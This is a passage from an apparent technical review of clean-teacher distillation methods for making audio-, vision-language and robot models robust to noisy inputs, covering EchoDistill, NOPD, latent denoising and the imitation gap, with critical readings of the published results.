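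In those experiments, the teacher was a larger model with the same input. In EchoDistill, the teacher is the same size as the student but receives a clean recording. In one hand-picked example, a speaker says there is never going to be peace in the area. Given a noisy recording, the untrained model continued "The speaker believes that peace will" with "always". A teacher with the clean recording should give "never" a higher probability, and the loss compares the two models' predictions at that position. After training, the model answered correctly from the same noisy recording.

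Student-written answers have a further advantage when the input is noisy. An answer written by the teacher reveals what was in the clean recording. If it begins "The plane", the student can predict much of the rest without using the audio. The student's own text contains only what the student could get from the noisy recording, so the best response at each position is still the averaged teacher.

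### One question through a training step

One published training record contains the question "What is producing the sound in the audio?" with the choices airplane, motorcycle, train and sports car. The correct answer is airplane, and the noise is water at 30 dB, which is faint. The program generates the student's answers and probabilities during training, so the record doesn't include them and the numbers below are invented.

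Suppose the student writes four answers: "Airplane", "The sound is an airplane", "Motorcycle" and "Train". For each answer $k$, the program averages the forward KL divergence over its $T_k$ tokens:

$$D_k=\frac1{T_k}\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(q_{k,t}\,\|\,p_{k,t}\big),$$

where $q$ is the teacher's distribution given the clean recording and $p$ the student's given the noisy one. If the teacher gives the four choices 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% and the student gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, then $D$ for the one-word answer is 0.34. In the longer answer the two models agree on most of the connecting words, so suppose the average is 0.10. The distillation loss is the mean of $D_k$ over all four answers, right or wrong. Because it covers the whole vocabulary, it raises the probability of "Airplane" even if the student never writes that word. X-OPD's reward applies only to tokens that the student does write.

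Each answer also earns a reward for being correct, plus a bonus for consistency:

$$r_k=r_k^{\text{task}}+\beta\,b_k\,e^{-D_k}.$$

The gate $b_k$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program also keeps the total between -1 and 2. With a task reward of 1 or 0 and $\beta=0.5$, the four rewards are 1.36, 1.45, 0 and 0. Training then compares the answers with one another, as in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages $A_k$ of 0.93, 1.07, -1.00 and -1.00.

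The gate matters most when all four answers are wrong. Without it, their rewards would differ only in the bonuses, and dividing by the standard deviation would turn even tiny differences into large advantages. Training would then reinforce a wrong answer for agreeing with the teacher. With the gate, all four rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero. The same scaling is a drawback when all four answers are right, because correct answers with below-average agreement still get a negative advantage.

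The clean-reference weight decides how hard to push each answer. It is the student's average probability per token, given the noisy recording, divided by the teacher's, given the clean one (both are geometric means):

$$w_k=\exp\big(\bar\ell_k^{\,\text{student, noisy}}-\bar\ell_k^{\,\text{teacher, clean}}\big),$$

$$L_{\text{policy}}=-\frac1K\sum_k\min\big(w_kA_k,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_k,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_k\big).$$

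Here $\bar\ell_k$ is the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens and $K$ is the number of answers. With $\epsilon=0.2$, training reinforces a good answer until the student's figure is 20% above the teacher's, and discourages a bad one until it is 20% below. The strength of the push is proportional to $w_k$, which is 0.5 for "Airplane" and 3 for "Motorcycle", so training pushes "Motorcycle" down about six times as hard as it pushes "Airplane" up. The formula sets no upper limit on the weight for a bad answer, although Luo and colleagues describe the clipping as a limit on extreme differences.

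The full loss is a weighted sum of the policy loss and the distillation loss. The finished model takes no more compute to run than it did before this training.

### Uneven gains across three models

Luo and colleagues trained on 14,397 pairs of clean and noisy recordings from MMAR, a set of questions about speech, music and other sounds, with ten types of noise at levels from -10 to 30 dB. MMAR has only about 1,000 questions, so many pairs presumably reuse a recording with different noise. The main test used 3,600 questions from a similar collection, MMAU, with noise at -10 dB. These are accuracies before and after training:

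| Questions about | Step-Audio-2-mini | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o-2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 59.17% → 59.75% | 59.00% → 59.17% | 63.63% → 64.69% |
| Everyday sounds | 63.50% → 63.67% | 58.17% → 66.83% | 61.92% → 62.18% |
| Speech | 55.42% → 55.29% | 60.80% → 62.89% | 57.27% → 58.49% |

One of the nine results accounts for more than 60% of the total gain, and the other eight improved by an average of 0.7 points. The 1.63-point lead claimed in the abstract is over the strongest of four rival methods, all designed to suppress the noise. That method averaged 59.81%, slightly below the 59.87% of the untreated models.

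The most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-Omni, the model that gained most. Over all 3,600 questions, training raised its accuracy on noisy recordings from 59.33% to 62.94%, a gain of 3.61 points (95% confidence interval 2.44 to 4.81) that closed about 21% of the gap to clean accuracy. Training corrected 297 answers and made 167 correct ones wrong. Two versions of noise augmentation reached 60.31% and 60.00% on noisy recordings, closing 4 to 6% of the gap. Training also raised accuracy on clean recordings, from 76.56% to 77.56%. The other two models have no equivalent check of clean accuracy.

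### Which parts of the method help

To separate the components, Luo and colleagues trained several reduced versions on Qwen2.5-Omni:

| Version | Accuracy at -10 dB |
|---|---|
| Before training | 59.33% |
| GRPO with the task reward only | 59.94% |
| Distillation only | 61.15% |
| GRPO with a KL term towards the clean teacher | 61.50% |
| EchoDistill with GRPO's usual weight | 60.97% |
| EchoDistill without the gate | 61.03% |
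| Full EchoDistill | 62.94% |

Distillation alone achieves half of the gain. The gate and the clean-reference weight seem to add the rest, but only together, since removing either one leaves the method slightly worse than plain distillation. The two may depend on each other, or the full version may have scored higher by chance. Each version was trained only once, and the published confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

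GRPO with a clean-teacher KL term is the strongest simple alternative, and EchoDistill's lead over it is uncertain. On 600 recordings, each mixed with two fresh samples of noise, the lead was 1.17 points, with an interval from -1.33 to 3.67. In a separate test, the intervals also included zero at every noise level. Both methods use a clean teacher, so the evidence supports having one more strongly than it supports EchoDistill's particular way of using it.

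### Weaker noise, new noise and other distortions

EchoDistill's benefit shrinks quickly as the noise gets quieter. On 1,200 questions, it improved on the untrained model by 6.00 points at -10 dB, 2.08 at -5 dB, 1.17 at 0 dB and 0.08 at 5 dB. At 10 dB it was 1.25 points worse, or 15 questions. Quieter noise leaves less to recover, which explains why the gain shrinks but not why it becomes a loss. The training data included recordings at 10 dB, so unfamiliarity with that noise level doesn't explain the loss either.

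Some of the gain carries over to new kinds of noise. On six kinds left out of training, including rain, keyboard typing and a ticking clock, accuracy at -10 dB rose from 64.78% to 66.78%. The interval for this gain, 0.11 to 4.00 points, barely excludes zero, and a second statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0535, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. At 0 dB the trained model was 0.33 points worse. It also scored higher on three other collections of questions at -10 dB, but only the 4.50-point gain on DREAM-TTS, which asks about spoken dialogues, was clearly larger than chance variation.

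Additive noise leaves the original signal in the mixture, but filtering, clipping, codec compression and room echo alter the signal itself. EchoDistill changed average accuracy by -0.47 points across 15 conditions that alter the signal, with an interval from -2.24 to 1.31. It did worse in ten conditions, equally well in three and better in two.

That result is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks, because the distortions lowered the untrained model's accuracy only from 76.33% to 75.36%, leaving about one point to recover. The trained model was also 0.33 points less accurate than the untrained model on the undistorted versions of the same recordings, so the distortions did not cause most of the small loss. A fair test of transfer would need echo or clipping that lowers accuracy as much as the noise did.

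### Whether the model uses the recording

A model can do well on audio questions without using the audio. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, found that Qwen2.5-Omni answered 48.7% of MMAU questions correctly without the recordings and 74.8% with them. Random guessing would score 25%. One question asks for the source of a "moo sound", which can be answered without listening. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) also reports that text-only models beat chance on MMAU.

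Luo and colleagues therefore replaced the recordings for 1,200 questions with unrelated audio, with the recordings of other questions in shuffled order, or with silence:

| Model | Right recording, noisy | Unrelated audio | Shuffled recordings | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.33% | 52.00% | 54.00% | 55.00% |
| After EchoDistill | 63.33% | 56.92% | 60.25% | 59.33% |

The trained model scored 3 to 6 points higher with the right recording than without it. All three differences were larger than chance variation, so the model does use the audio. But the untrained model also scored higher with the right recording, and training changed the three differences by only +1.09, -0.25 and +1.67 points.

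Given silence instead of the recording, the trained model answered more questions correctly than the untrained model did with the actual recording. Training raised accuracy by 6.00 points with the actual recording, 4.33 with silence, 4.92 with unrelated audio and 6.25 with shuffled recordings. Most of the improvement at -10 dB therefore doesn't depend on hearing the recording better. The model may have become better at guessing from the question and the choices, or less easily distracted by useless sound.

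Silence isn't a perfect control. *When Silence Matters* (2025) treats silence, synthetic noise and unrelated sounds as possible sources of interference, even for questions that need no audio. For this reason, Foo and colleagues leave out the recording altogether. Testing both versions of Qwen2.5-Omni without a recording would help distinguish better guessing from resistance to distraction.

Open-ended questions give the model no list of answers to guess from. On 300 of them, a judge model rated the trained model's answers correct 12.00 percentage points more often with the right recording than with unrelated audio, and 13.67 points more often than with silence. This is good evidence that the trained model uses the recording. However, it scored only 2.00 points higher than the untrained model, with an interval from -4.33 to 8.33.

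In another test, noise covered only the part of the recording that mattered most to the model's answer. The untrained model scored 68.30%, EchoDistill 68.09%, and the version trained by GRPO with a KL term 63.83%. EchoDistill avoided the loss caused by the simpler method but didn't improve on the untrained model. On the clean versions of these 470 recordings, EchoDistill's accuracy was 1.91 points lower than the untrained model's.

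All these controls remove the spoken words along with everything else. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) proposes a stricter check that replaces the recording with a synthetic voice reading its transcript. The words stay the same, so any advantage of the original recording must come mostly from how it sounds. On questions about patterns such as stress and pitch, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.0% with the original recordings, only 1.8 points more than with the synthetic readings.

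Qwen2.5-Omni's early layers often contained the information missing from its answers. A simple classifier using those layers identified which of two segments had the higher pitch 88.0% of the time, while the model itself was right 54.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Peng and colleagues trained the model on such questions with correct answers, its score on stress, pitch and similar patterns rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, and the advantage of the original recording grew to 38.9 points. Better use of the audio produces this kind of growth in such a check. EchoDistill has been through weaker checks, which showed no comparable growth alongside its gains.

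### When the clean teacher is wrong

A clean recording doesn't guarantee a correct teacher. Luo and colleagues divided 3,596 of the noisy test questions according to whether the teacher had answered correctly. The question counts and the middle column below follow from their published percentages:

| Training | Teacher right (2,164 questions) | Teacher wrong (1,432 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 39.8% |
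| Noisy recordings with correct answers | 71.6% | 43.4% |
| GRPO with a KL term towards the clean teacher | 73.6% | 43.3% |
| EchoDistill | 76.8% | 42.1% |

Training on correct answers alone helped only on questions the teacher got wrong. About three quarters of EchoDistill's extra correct answers were on questions the teacher got right, as one would expect from learning to reproduce the teacher's responses. On questions the teacher got wrong, EchoDistill still improved on the untrained model, but less than the other two methods did.

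The gate blocked the bonus for 97.79% of the teacher's identifiable mistakes. But it doesn't apply to the distillation loss, which pulls the student towards the teacher's distribution even when the teacher is wrong. When the teacher was wrong, the student gave the same wrong answer 34.15% of the time, almost unchanged from 33.87% before training. Training on correct answers lowered this to 31.08%. A natural variant of EchoDistill would drop the distillation loss whenever the teacher's answer is wrong, since the program already has the correct answers.

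In the audit, the teacher was wrong on 40% of the questions, although the same model gets only 23% wrong on clean recordings in the main test. The audit may judge answers differently, so its division of the teacher's answers into right and wrong is less certain than the percentages suggest.

### Cleaning the audio or learning to decline

Every result for EchoDistill so far comes from its developers. Two rival methods from 2026 leave the audio-language model's weights unchanged, but no one has compared either with EchoDistill on the same test.

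Yin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Focus Then Listen*, clean the recording before an audio-language model processes it. Their program separates speech from other sounds and uses a language model to identify which of the two the user's question concerns. The audio-language model then receives that part mixed with some of the original recording. At -10 dB, this lowered Qwen3-Omni's word error rate from 20.42% to 18.61%. It helped more with identifying other sounds beneath loud speech, where the score rose from 31.33 to 37.27. But Audio Flamingo 3, another audio-language model, had a lower word error rate with a slightly worse separation tool than with a better one (23.83% compared with 25.39%), possibly because aggressive cleaning removes faint but useful cues.

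*AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clean teacher but trains only eight vectors, inserted between the recording and the question. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which has billions of parameters, these vectors total 28,672 parameters. The training target is the same model's answer to the clean recording, so training doesn't require labelled answers.

The results again depend on the model. On MMAU with noise at 0 and 10 dB, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 74.7%, while its accuracy on clean recordings rose by only 1.9 points. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy in noise fell from 67.8% to 67.2%. On another collection, SAKURA, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy rose by 9.8 points in noise, but also by 9.2 points on clean recordings, where its refusal rate fell from 16.2% to zero. The vectors were trained without echo, and on average they reduced the accuracy lost to echo only from 6.4 to 5.5 points.

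AnchorPrompt also trains the model to reply that it cannot determine the answer when the recording is silent or the noise reaches -20 dB. Before training, Qwen2.5-Omni chose an answer to 73.3% of MMAU questions about silent recordings. After training, it chose an answer to none of them but still answered every question about a clean recording. At -20 dB, the share of questions for which it chose an answer fell from 59.4% to 8.3%. The training included both conditions, so these figures don't show that the model can recognise missing evidence in general. EchoDistill doesn't train the model to say when it cannot determine the answer, and it rewards a lucky guess as much as an answer that the recording supports.

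A fixed noise level is a crude rule for when a model should decline to answer, because a siren may be obvious at -20 dB while a single word is lost at 0 dB. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026) instead uses the audio encoder's output to predict whether the model can hear the speech reliably. In three model families, this worked better than using the signal-to-noise ratio or the model's uncertainty about its own answer.

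## Vision-language models that learn from their own answers on clean images

Noise level is a crude guide to whether an audio-language model can still answer questions about a recording, and the visible severity of damage to a picture isn't a much better one for vision-language models. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found that mild glass blur, which makes a picture look as if seen through textured glass, lowered nine open models' scores on MMBench, a standard test of visual understanding, by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Heavy JPEG compression lowered the scores of the six Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point on average.

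### Mild damage that does more harm than severe damage

The benchmark has 133 settings, made up of 42 kinds of damage at three strengths each and seven changes with no strength setting, such as turning the picture upside down. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, using 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a collection of professional-level problems in 30 subjects. Nine of the models answered directly, and the other two were versions that reason at length first.

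The researchers also asked the questions without the pictures. Accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so MMBench is the better test of how damage affects a model's use of pictures. These are average losses on MMBench, in percentage points, at low, middle and high strength:

| Damage | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
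| Elastic distortion | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

Saxena and colleagues suggest that shifting the position of fine detail hurts most because the image encoder depends on each patch of a picture looking a certain way. Noise and compression leave the layout of a patch intact.

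Glass blur did the most harm at its lowest strength, which may be a quirk of the settings. Glass blur normally shuffles neighbouring pixels at random and blurs them, but only the width of the blur changes between strengths. If the shuffling stays the same, a wider blur may smooth over the jagged edges it leaves, which could make the "low" version the hardest. Averaged over all kinds of damage, however, the models lost more of the picture's benefit on MMBench as strength increased, from 1.6% at low strength to 9.7% at high strength.

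Some of the other large losses also need careful interpretation. Enlarging a picture sixfold shouldn't remove anything from it, so the 30-point loss may come from how software crops or resizes the result. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, inverting the colours by 10.1 and mirroring by 6.9, but the scoring kept the original answers. If a question asks which animal is on the left, mirroring the picture changes the correct answer, and a model that gives the new answer loses the point.

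Larger models were not reliably more robust. Qwen3-VL lost more than a tenth of its MMBench accuracy in 3.8%, 5.3% and 3.8% of settings at 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, and InternVL3.5 did so in 9.8%, 8.3% and 9.0% at 4, 8 and 14 billion. The largest Qwen3-VL made the fewest errors on damaged pictures, partly because it also made the fewest on clean ones. On MMMU-Pro, the larger Qwen3-VL models lost more accuracy than the smallest, probably because they had gained more from the pictures. Saxena and colleagues conclude that a model's family matters more than its size. But they tested only one to three sizes per family, and the 30-billion model uses just 3 billion parameters at a time, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit from size.

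Reasoning at length didn't make up for a poor image. On clean MMMU-Pro questions, the reasoning version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 50.0%, compared with 35.2% for the version that answers directly. But the most harmful setting lowered the reasoning version's score by 23.1 points and the direct version's by only about 9.

### One model as both teacher and student

If a model answers differently when its image is damaged, the difference can serve as a training signal even without a known correct answer. *Self-Boosting Vision-Language Models with Noisy Student On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this idea in a method called NOPD. Like EchoDistill, NOPD uses on-policy distillation, but its teacher and student share one set of weights, and it needs no labels, rewards or outside model.

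For each training picture, the program picks one of three kinds of damage at random:

- It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.08 and 0.38.
- It shrinks the picture by a factor of two or four.
- It raises every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power between 0.5 and 2. This changes a mid-grey of 0.5 to somewhere between 0.25 and 0.71.

The model writes an answer $y$ to a question about the damaged picture $x'$. It then processes the same question and answer with the clean picture $x$, which gives a second set of probabilities for each token. Leaving the question out of the notation, the loss is

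$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x',y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,]\big)\Big].$$

This is reverse KL, with the student's distribution first. X-OPD's reward for spoken questions has the same aim but uses only the tokens the student wrote, whereas NOPD compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary.

The symbol sg ("stop gradient") makes the program treat the clean-picture probabilities as fixed numbers when it works out how to change the weights. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by making the clean-picture answers less certain, as it can with an ordinary consistency loss. At the extreme, the model could reach zero loss by giving the same output for every picture. Liu and colleagues' CLIP encoder collapsed in much this way when they left out the term that held its clean embeddings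 in place.

The stopped gradient removes the direct incentive to collapse, but the model can still collapse. Both predictions come from the same weights, so a training step that changes one will usually change the other, and a model that ignored its images would still have a loss of zero. A frozen teacher would protect against this better. The accuracy figures show no sign of collapse in NOPD's models.

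### Gains on clean pictures

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 100 steps on about 2,100 geometry problems from a collection called Geometry3K. They compared NOPD with methods that use correct answers or a teacher ten times as large:

| Training | Geometry3K validation | MathVista | MathVision | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 68.4% | 25.1% | 38.3% |
| Large teacher's written answers | 37.0% | 70.2% | 26.2% | 38.3% |
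| GRPO with correct answers | 51.0% | 72.3% | 28.1% | 41.8% |
| On-policy distillation from the large teacher | 52.0% | 73.1% | 28.1% | 42.0% |
| NOPD | 53.7% | 75.8% | 30.9% | 43.3% |

The 20-point gain is striking because the model was given no correct answers during training, and it also improved on three tests it hadn't trained for. The smaller and newer Qwen3.5-2B started from much higher geometry scores and gained 2.9 to 4.8 points across six tests. On that model, the two strongest rival methods each did slightly better than NOPD on two of the tests.

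Training may have improved how the model reads diagrams, as one hand-picked example illustrates. The diagram shows two chords of a circle, with lengths $3x-4$ and 14, both at a distance of 8 from the centre. Chords at the same distance from the centre have the same length, so $3x-4=14$ and $x=6$. Before training, the model took the first chord to be 16 long and answered 20/3. After training, it read both distances from the diagram and answered 6.

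A larger experiment used about 129,000 questions about everyday pictures, charts and mathematics. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained an average of 5.6 points across 12 tests, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 2.3 and GLM-4.6V-Flash 1.6. The last two are stronger models with less room to improve. The paper reports improvements on ten of the 12 tests for GLM-4.6V-Flash, but its published scores show nine improvements, one tie and two small losses.

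### Which choices mattered

The researchers varied the method on Qwen3.5-2B. These are scores on MathVista after training on Geometry3K:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% |
| NOPD: reverse KL, teacher always identical to the student | 80.4% |
| Forward KL | 78.1% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two | 79.8% |
| Teacher frozen at its original weights | 76.9% |
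| Teacher a moving average of the student's past weights | 79.1% |
| Loss computed only on the tokens the student wrote | 79.1% |

The frozen teacher, which EchoDistill and most of the earlier methods use, achieved less than a fifth of the gain. This makes sense if the goal is a higher score on clean pictures, because a student that copies a frozen version of itself can bring its answers on damaged pictures up to its old standard on clean ones, but its training targets are no better than that standard. The researchers suggest that a teacher with up-to-date weights improves along with the student and so provides better targets.

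On Geometry3K's test questions, accuracy was 73.2% before training, 77.1% after training with only noise, and 78.0% after training with all three kinds of damage. Training without any damage gave 73.6%. In that case the teacher and student have the same weights and are given the same picture, so the loss is exactly zero and training should change nothing. The 0.4-point difference therefore suggests how much a score can move by chance, and the 0.8-point gain with a frozen teacher is not much larger.

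NOPD also shortened the model's answers. On MathVista, Qwen3.5-2B used 57.9% fewer tokens while its accuracy rose by 4.3 points.

### No tests on damaged pictures

*Self-Boosting Vision-Language Models with Noisy Student On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses deliberately damaged images only in training and reports no scores on them. The results are good evidence that NOPD improves visual reasoning, but they are not evidence of robustness. Accuracy on clean images can rise while the loss from damage also grows, as happened in the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL.

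The three kinds of damage NOPD trains on also aren't the most harmful. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, light Gaussian noise and small brightness changes made almost no difference, while glass blur, elastic distortion and enlargement caused large losses. Geirhos and colleagues' results with unfamiliar noise give reason to doubt that training on noise would help with those.

A simple experiment is missing: testing the same three models on damaged MMBench pictures. NOPD changed their scores on the clean pictures by no more than 0.2 points in either direction, so any larger gain on the damaged ones would suggest that training had reduced the losses caused by damage.

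### How the direction of KL affects confidence

Reverse KL scored 2.3 points higher than forward KL in NOPD's comparison, but it can also make a student overconfident. In the earlier road-sign example, 60% of the digits behind one smudge were a 3 and 40% were an 8. With a teacher that is 99% sure each time, the best forward KL student gives the 3 a probability of 59.8%. The best reverse KL student averages the teacher's log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability of a 3 divided by that of an 8:

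$$0.6\ln99-0.4\ln99=0.2\ln99=0.92,$$

which corresponds to a probability of 71.5%. If the teacher's confidence is accurate, the 3 is right 59.8% of the time, so the reverse KL student is about 12 points too confident. If the two digits were equally common, both students would give 50%.

Overconfidence matters when another program acts on the probability. For example, consider a system that requests a second picture whenever the student's confidence is below 70%. It would request one with the forward KL student, but with the reverse KL student it would proceed without one and be wrong in four cases out of ten.

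An overconfident student can nevertheless get a better score. Suppose a test draws answers at random according to the student's probabilities. The forward KL student is then right

$$0.598^2+0.402^2=51.9\%$$

of the time, and the reverse KL student 54.2%, because it picks the more common answer more often. Neither student knows more about the picture than the other. If the test always took the most probable answer, both would score 59.8%.

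NOPD compared losses by drawing 16 random answers per question from Qwen3.5-2B and averaging the results, so part of reverse KL's advantage may come from sharper probabilities and not from better reasoning. Sharper probabilities can't easily explain the improvement in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was tested by always taking the most probable token. The paper doesn't measure whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy. Repeating the comparison of losses without random sampling would help settle whether sharper probabilities account for part of reverse KL's advantage.

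### Damaging internal features instead of pictures

In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) test models on damaged pictures but train them only on undamaged ones. In these models, a small network called a projector converts the image encoder's patch embeddings into visual tokens, which the language model reads along with the question. Latent denoising damages these tokens during training.

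During training, the program replaces about 2% of the tokens with a learned "mask" token and mixes noise into another 10%:

$$\tilde z_i=(1-\tau_i)z_i+\tau_i\epsilon_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the original token, $\epsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise and $\tau_i$ is a random number between 0 and 0.15. Patches that stand out are more likely to get noise, and unimportant ones are more likely to disappear entirely. The language model processes visual tokens in order and can't look ahead, so it would have little chance of reconstructing an important patch from nothing.

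A small decoder then tries to recover the clean features of the damaged patches from a middle layer of the language model. The targets come from a frozen image encoder that receives the undamaged picture. Three losses train the decoder to match each patch's features, preserve the similarities between patches, and make each result closer to its own target than to those of other damaged patches. The third loss discourages the model from giving every patch the same features. Training adds these losses to the ordinary loss on correct answers, so the method needs labelled data. Developers remove the decoder after training, so the finished model takes no more compute to run than before.

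On clean pictures, latent denoising improved 15 to 18 of 18 scores, depending on the model. For the tests on damaged pictures, Parikh and colleagues applied noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults such as compression at the highest ImageNet-C severity. Apart from one test with a different scale, gains on two models ranged from 0.7 to 8.4 points. Averaging the other ten tests gives these scores for Qwen-2.5-VL:

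| Training | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without denoising | 75.9 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 66.3 | 59.3 |
| With latent denoising | 77.7 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 69.5 | 62.5 |

The method closed a third of the gap for weather effects, a fifth for digital faults and about a tenth for noise and blur. More than half of the average gain also appears on clean pictures, so much of it is general improvement. The accuracy lost to damage fell by only 0.9 to 1.4 points. For noise, the loss fell from 26.8 to 25.7 points.

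Even so, a small reduction across all four families is encouraging, because the training contained none of them. Damaging internal features may avoid the problem Geirhos and colleagues found, in which a network adapts to the particular look of one distortion. The experiment lacks a comparison with noise augmentation. The baseline had the same training without denoising or damaged pictures, so the results don't show whether adding ordinary noise and blur to the training pictures would have worked as well or better.

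Parikh and colleagues left the image encoders in their LLaVA models unchanged. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* that encoders trained to resist attacks can do worse than ordinary CLIP on photographs that are naturally hard to classify, so switching to such an encoder does not always help with difficult images.

### Safety behaviour when pictures are noisy

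Developers mostly use clean pictures when they train vision-language models to refuse harmful requests and avoid abusive language. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that random Gaussian noise, which isn't designed to attack a particular model, made every model it tested less helpful and more likely to produce toxic text when a prompt invited it. The test measured toxic output, which is related to refusal but distinct from it, because a model can avoid abusive language without refusing to answer.

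*When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) studies refusals directly. It tests a model on the same question with a clean picture and with a copy blurred at a radius of 30, under both default settings and added safety constraints, and measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Comparing this uncertainty with refusals can help show whether a model refuses because of the request or because it can't make out the picture. The blur is 12 times as wide as the strongest Gaussian blur tested by Saxena and colleagues, so it removes nearly all fine detail, which ordinary camera blur rarely does.

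Clean-to-noisy training could in principle restore refusals. If the teacher refuses a request with a clean picture, the student can learn to refuse the same request when the picture is noisy. This should work best when the harmful part is in the text, which the noise leaves intact, as in Irpan, Turner and colleagues' training against jailbreaks. If only the picture reveals that a request is harmful, heavy damage may hide the reason for refusing, and the student can at best weigh what the picture might show.

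Fine-tuning on noisy pictures with ordinary questions is less promising, because few of those questions are requests that a model ought to refuse. It might make the model more helpful in noise without making it safer. No published study has tested how NOPD or latent denoising affects refusals, so their effect on safety is unknown. A proper test would use clean and noisy versions of each picture, and would include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

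## Robots and reasoning models whose teacher sees more than they can

A vision-language model can weigh what a blurred picture might show and give the most likely answer, but a robot with a blurred camera has to move, and its best move may be one that nobody with a clear view would make.

Suppose a car is trained to drive in fog by a teacher that sees the scene without the fog. The teacher keeps its speed when the road is empty and brakes hard when a pedestrian is crossing. The student sees only the fog, which looks the same in both cases. If 5% of these scenes contain a pedestrian, the best student under forward KL is the averaged teacher, which keeps its speed 95% of the time and brakes hard 5% of the time. A sensible driver would slow down gently, but the student never learns to because the teacher never does it. At ten decisions a second, the student would brake hard about once every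 two seconds, whether or not anyone was crossing.

Some invented costs show how bad this is:

| Action | Cost if the road is empty | Cost if there is a pedestrian | Average cost in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Brake hard | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| Slow down | 2 | 10 | 2.4 |

The teacher always picks an action with no penalty. Slowing down incurs an average penalty of 2.4, which is due to the fog itself. A student that makes one decision per scene and copies the teacher's mix of actions incurs a penalty of 48.5, about 46 of which comes from copying.

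Having the student predict a speed instead of choosing an action hardly helps. If the teacher drives at 50 km/h 95% of the time and stops otherwise, a student trained on squared error drives at the mean, 47.5 km/h, and one trained on absolute error drives at the median, 50 km/h.

### The imitation gap, premise by premise

This loss from copying a better-informed teacher is the imitation gap. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, use the term for the difference in behaviour that causes this loss. The argument that copying fails goes as follows:

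1. The teacher's action depends on something that the student can't work out from its input, including anything it remembers.
2. Training rewards the student only for agreeing with the teacher.
3. The best student therefore mixes the teacher's actions, in proportion to how often each one goes with what the student sees.
4. A teacher that knows the situation has no reason to hedge or to gather information, so those actions are missing from the mixture.
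5. What matters in use is the outcome, and under uncertainty hedging or gathering information often leads to the best one.

Weihs and colleagues prove the third step for cross-entropy and a student flexible enough to represent any behaviour. More data or a larger student won't change the conclusion, because the student already copies the teacher as well as possible. The other premises can be false in particular cases. The fifth is usually false for a classifier that has to name a digit, because it has no option like "slow down" and its best available answer is the most likely digit.

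Weihs and colleagues use two toy problems to show how much a student can lose by copying a teacher that sees more. In one, an agent chooses among four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the agent can find only by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and the good one changes every time. A teacher that knows the good door gets 2. A student that copies it picks among the three at random and averages −2/3. The student would do better to learn the code, but it never sees the teacher enter one. If the code is long, further training with rewards is then unlikely to help, because the student has learned to ignore the first door.

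In the other problem, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end and can see only a short distance. Its best plan is to walk to either end and turn round if the goal isn't there. A teacher that knows where the goal is walks straight to it, going left half the time and right half the time. The student copies the teacher without knowing where the goal is, so it moves left or right at random until it can see an end wall. In a corridor with ten squares on each side and a view of one square, the best plan takes 19 steps on average. The student takes 91, because a random walk needs about $9^2$ steps to get nine squares from its start. Weihs and colleagues confirmed in a two-dimensional version that students learned better behaviour from teachers whose view was closer to their own.

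Their remedy, ADVISOR, changes the second premise. It mixes imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes:

$$L=w\cdot L_{\text{imitation}}+(1-w)\cdot L_{\text{reward}}.$$

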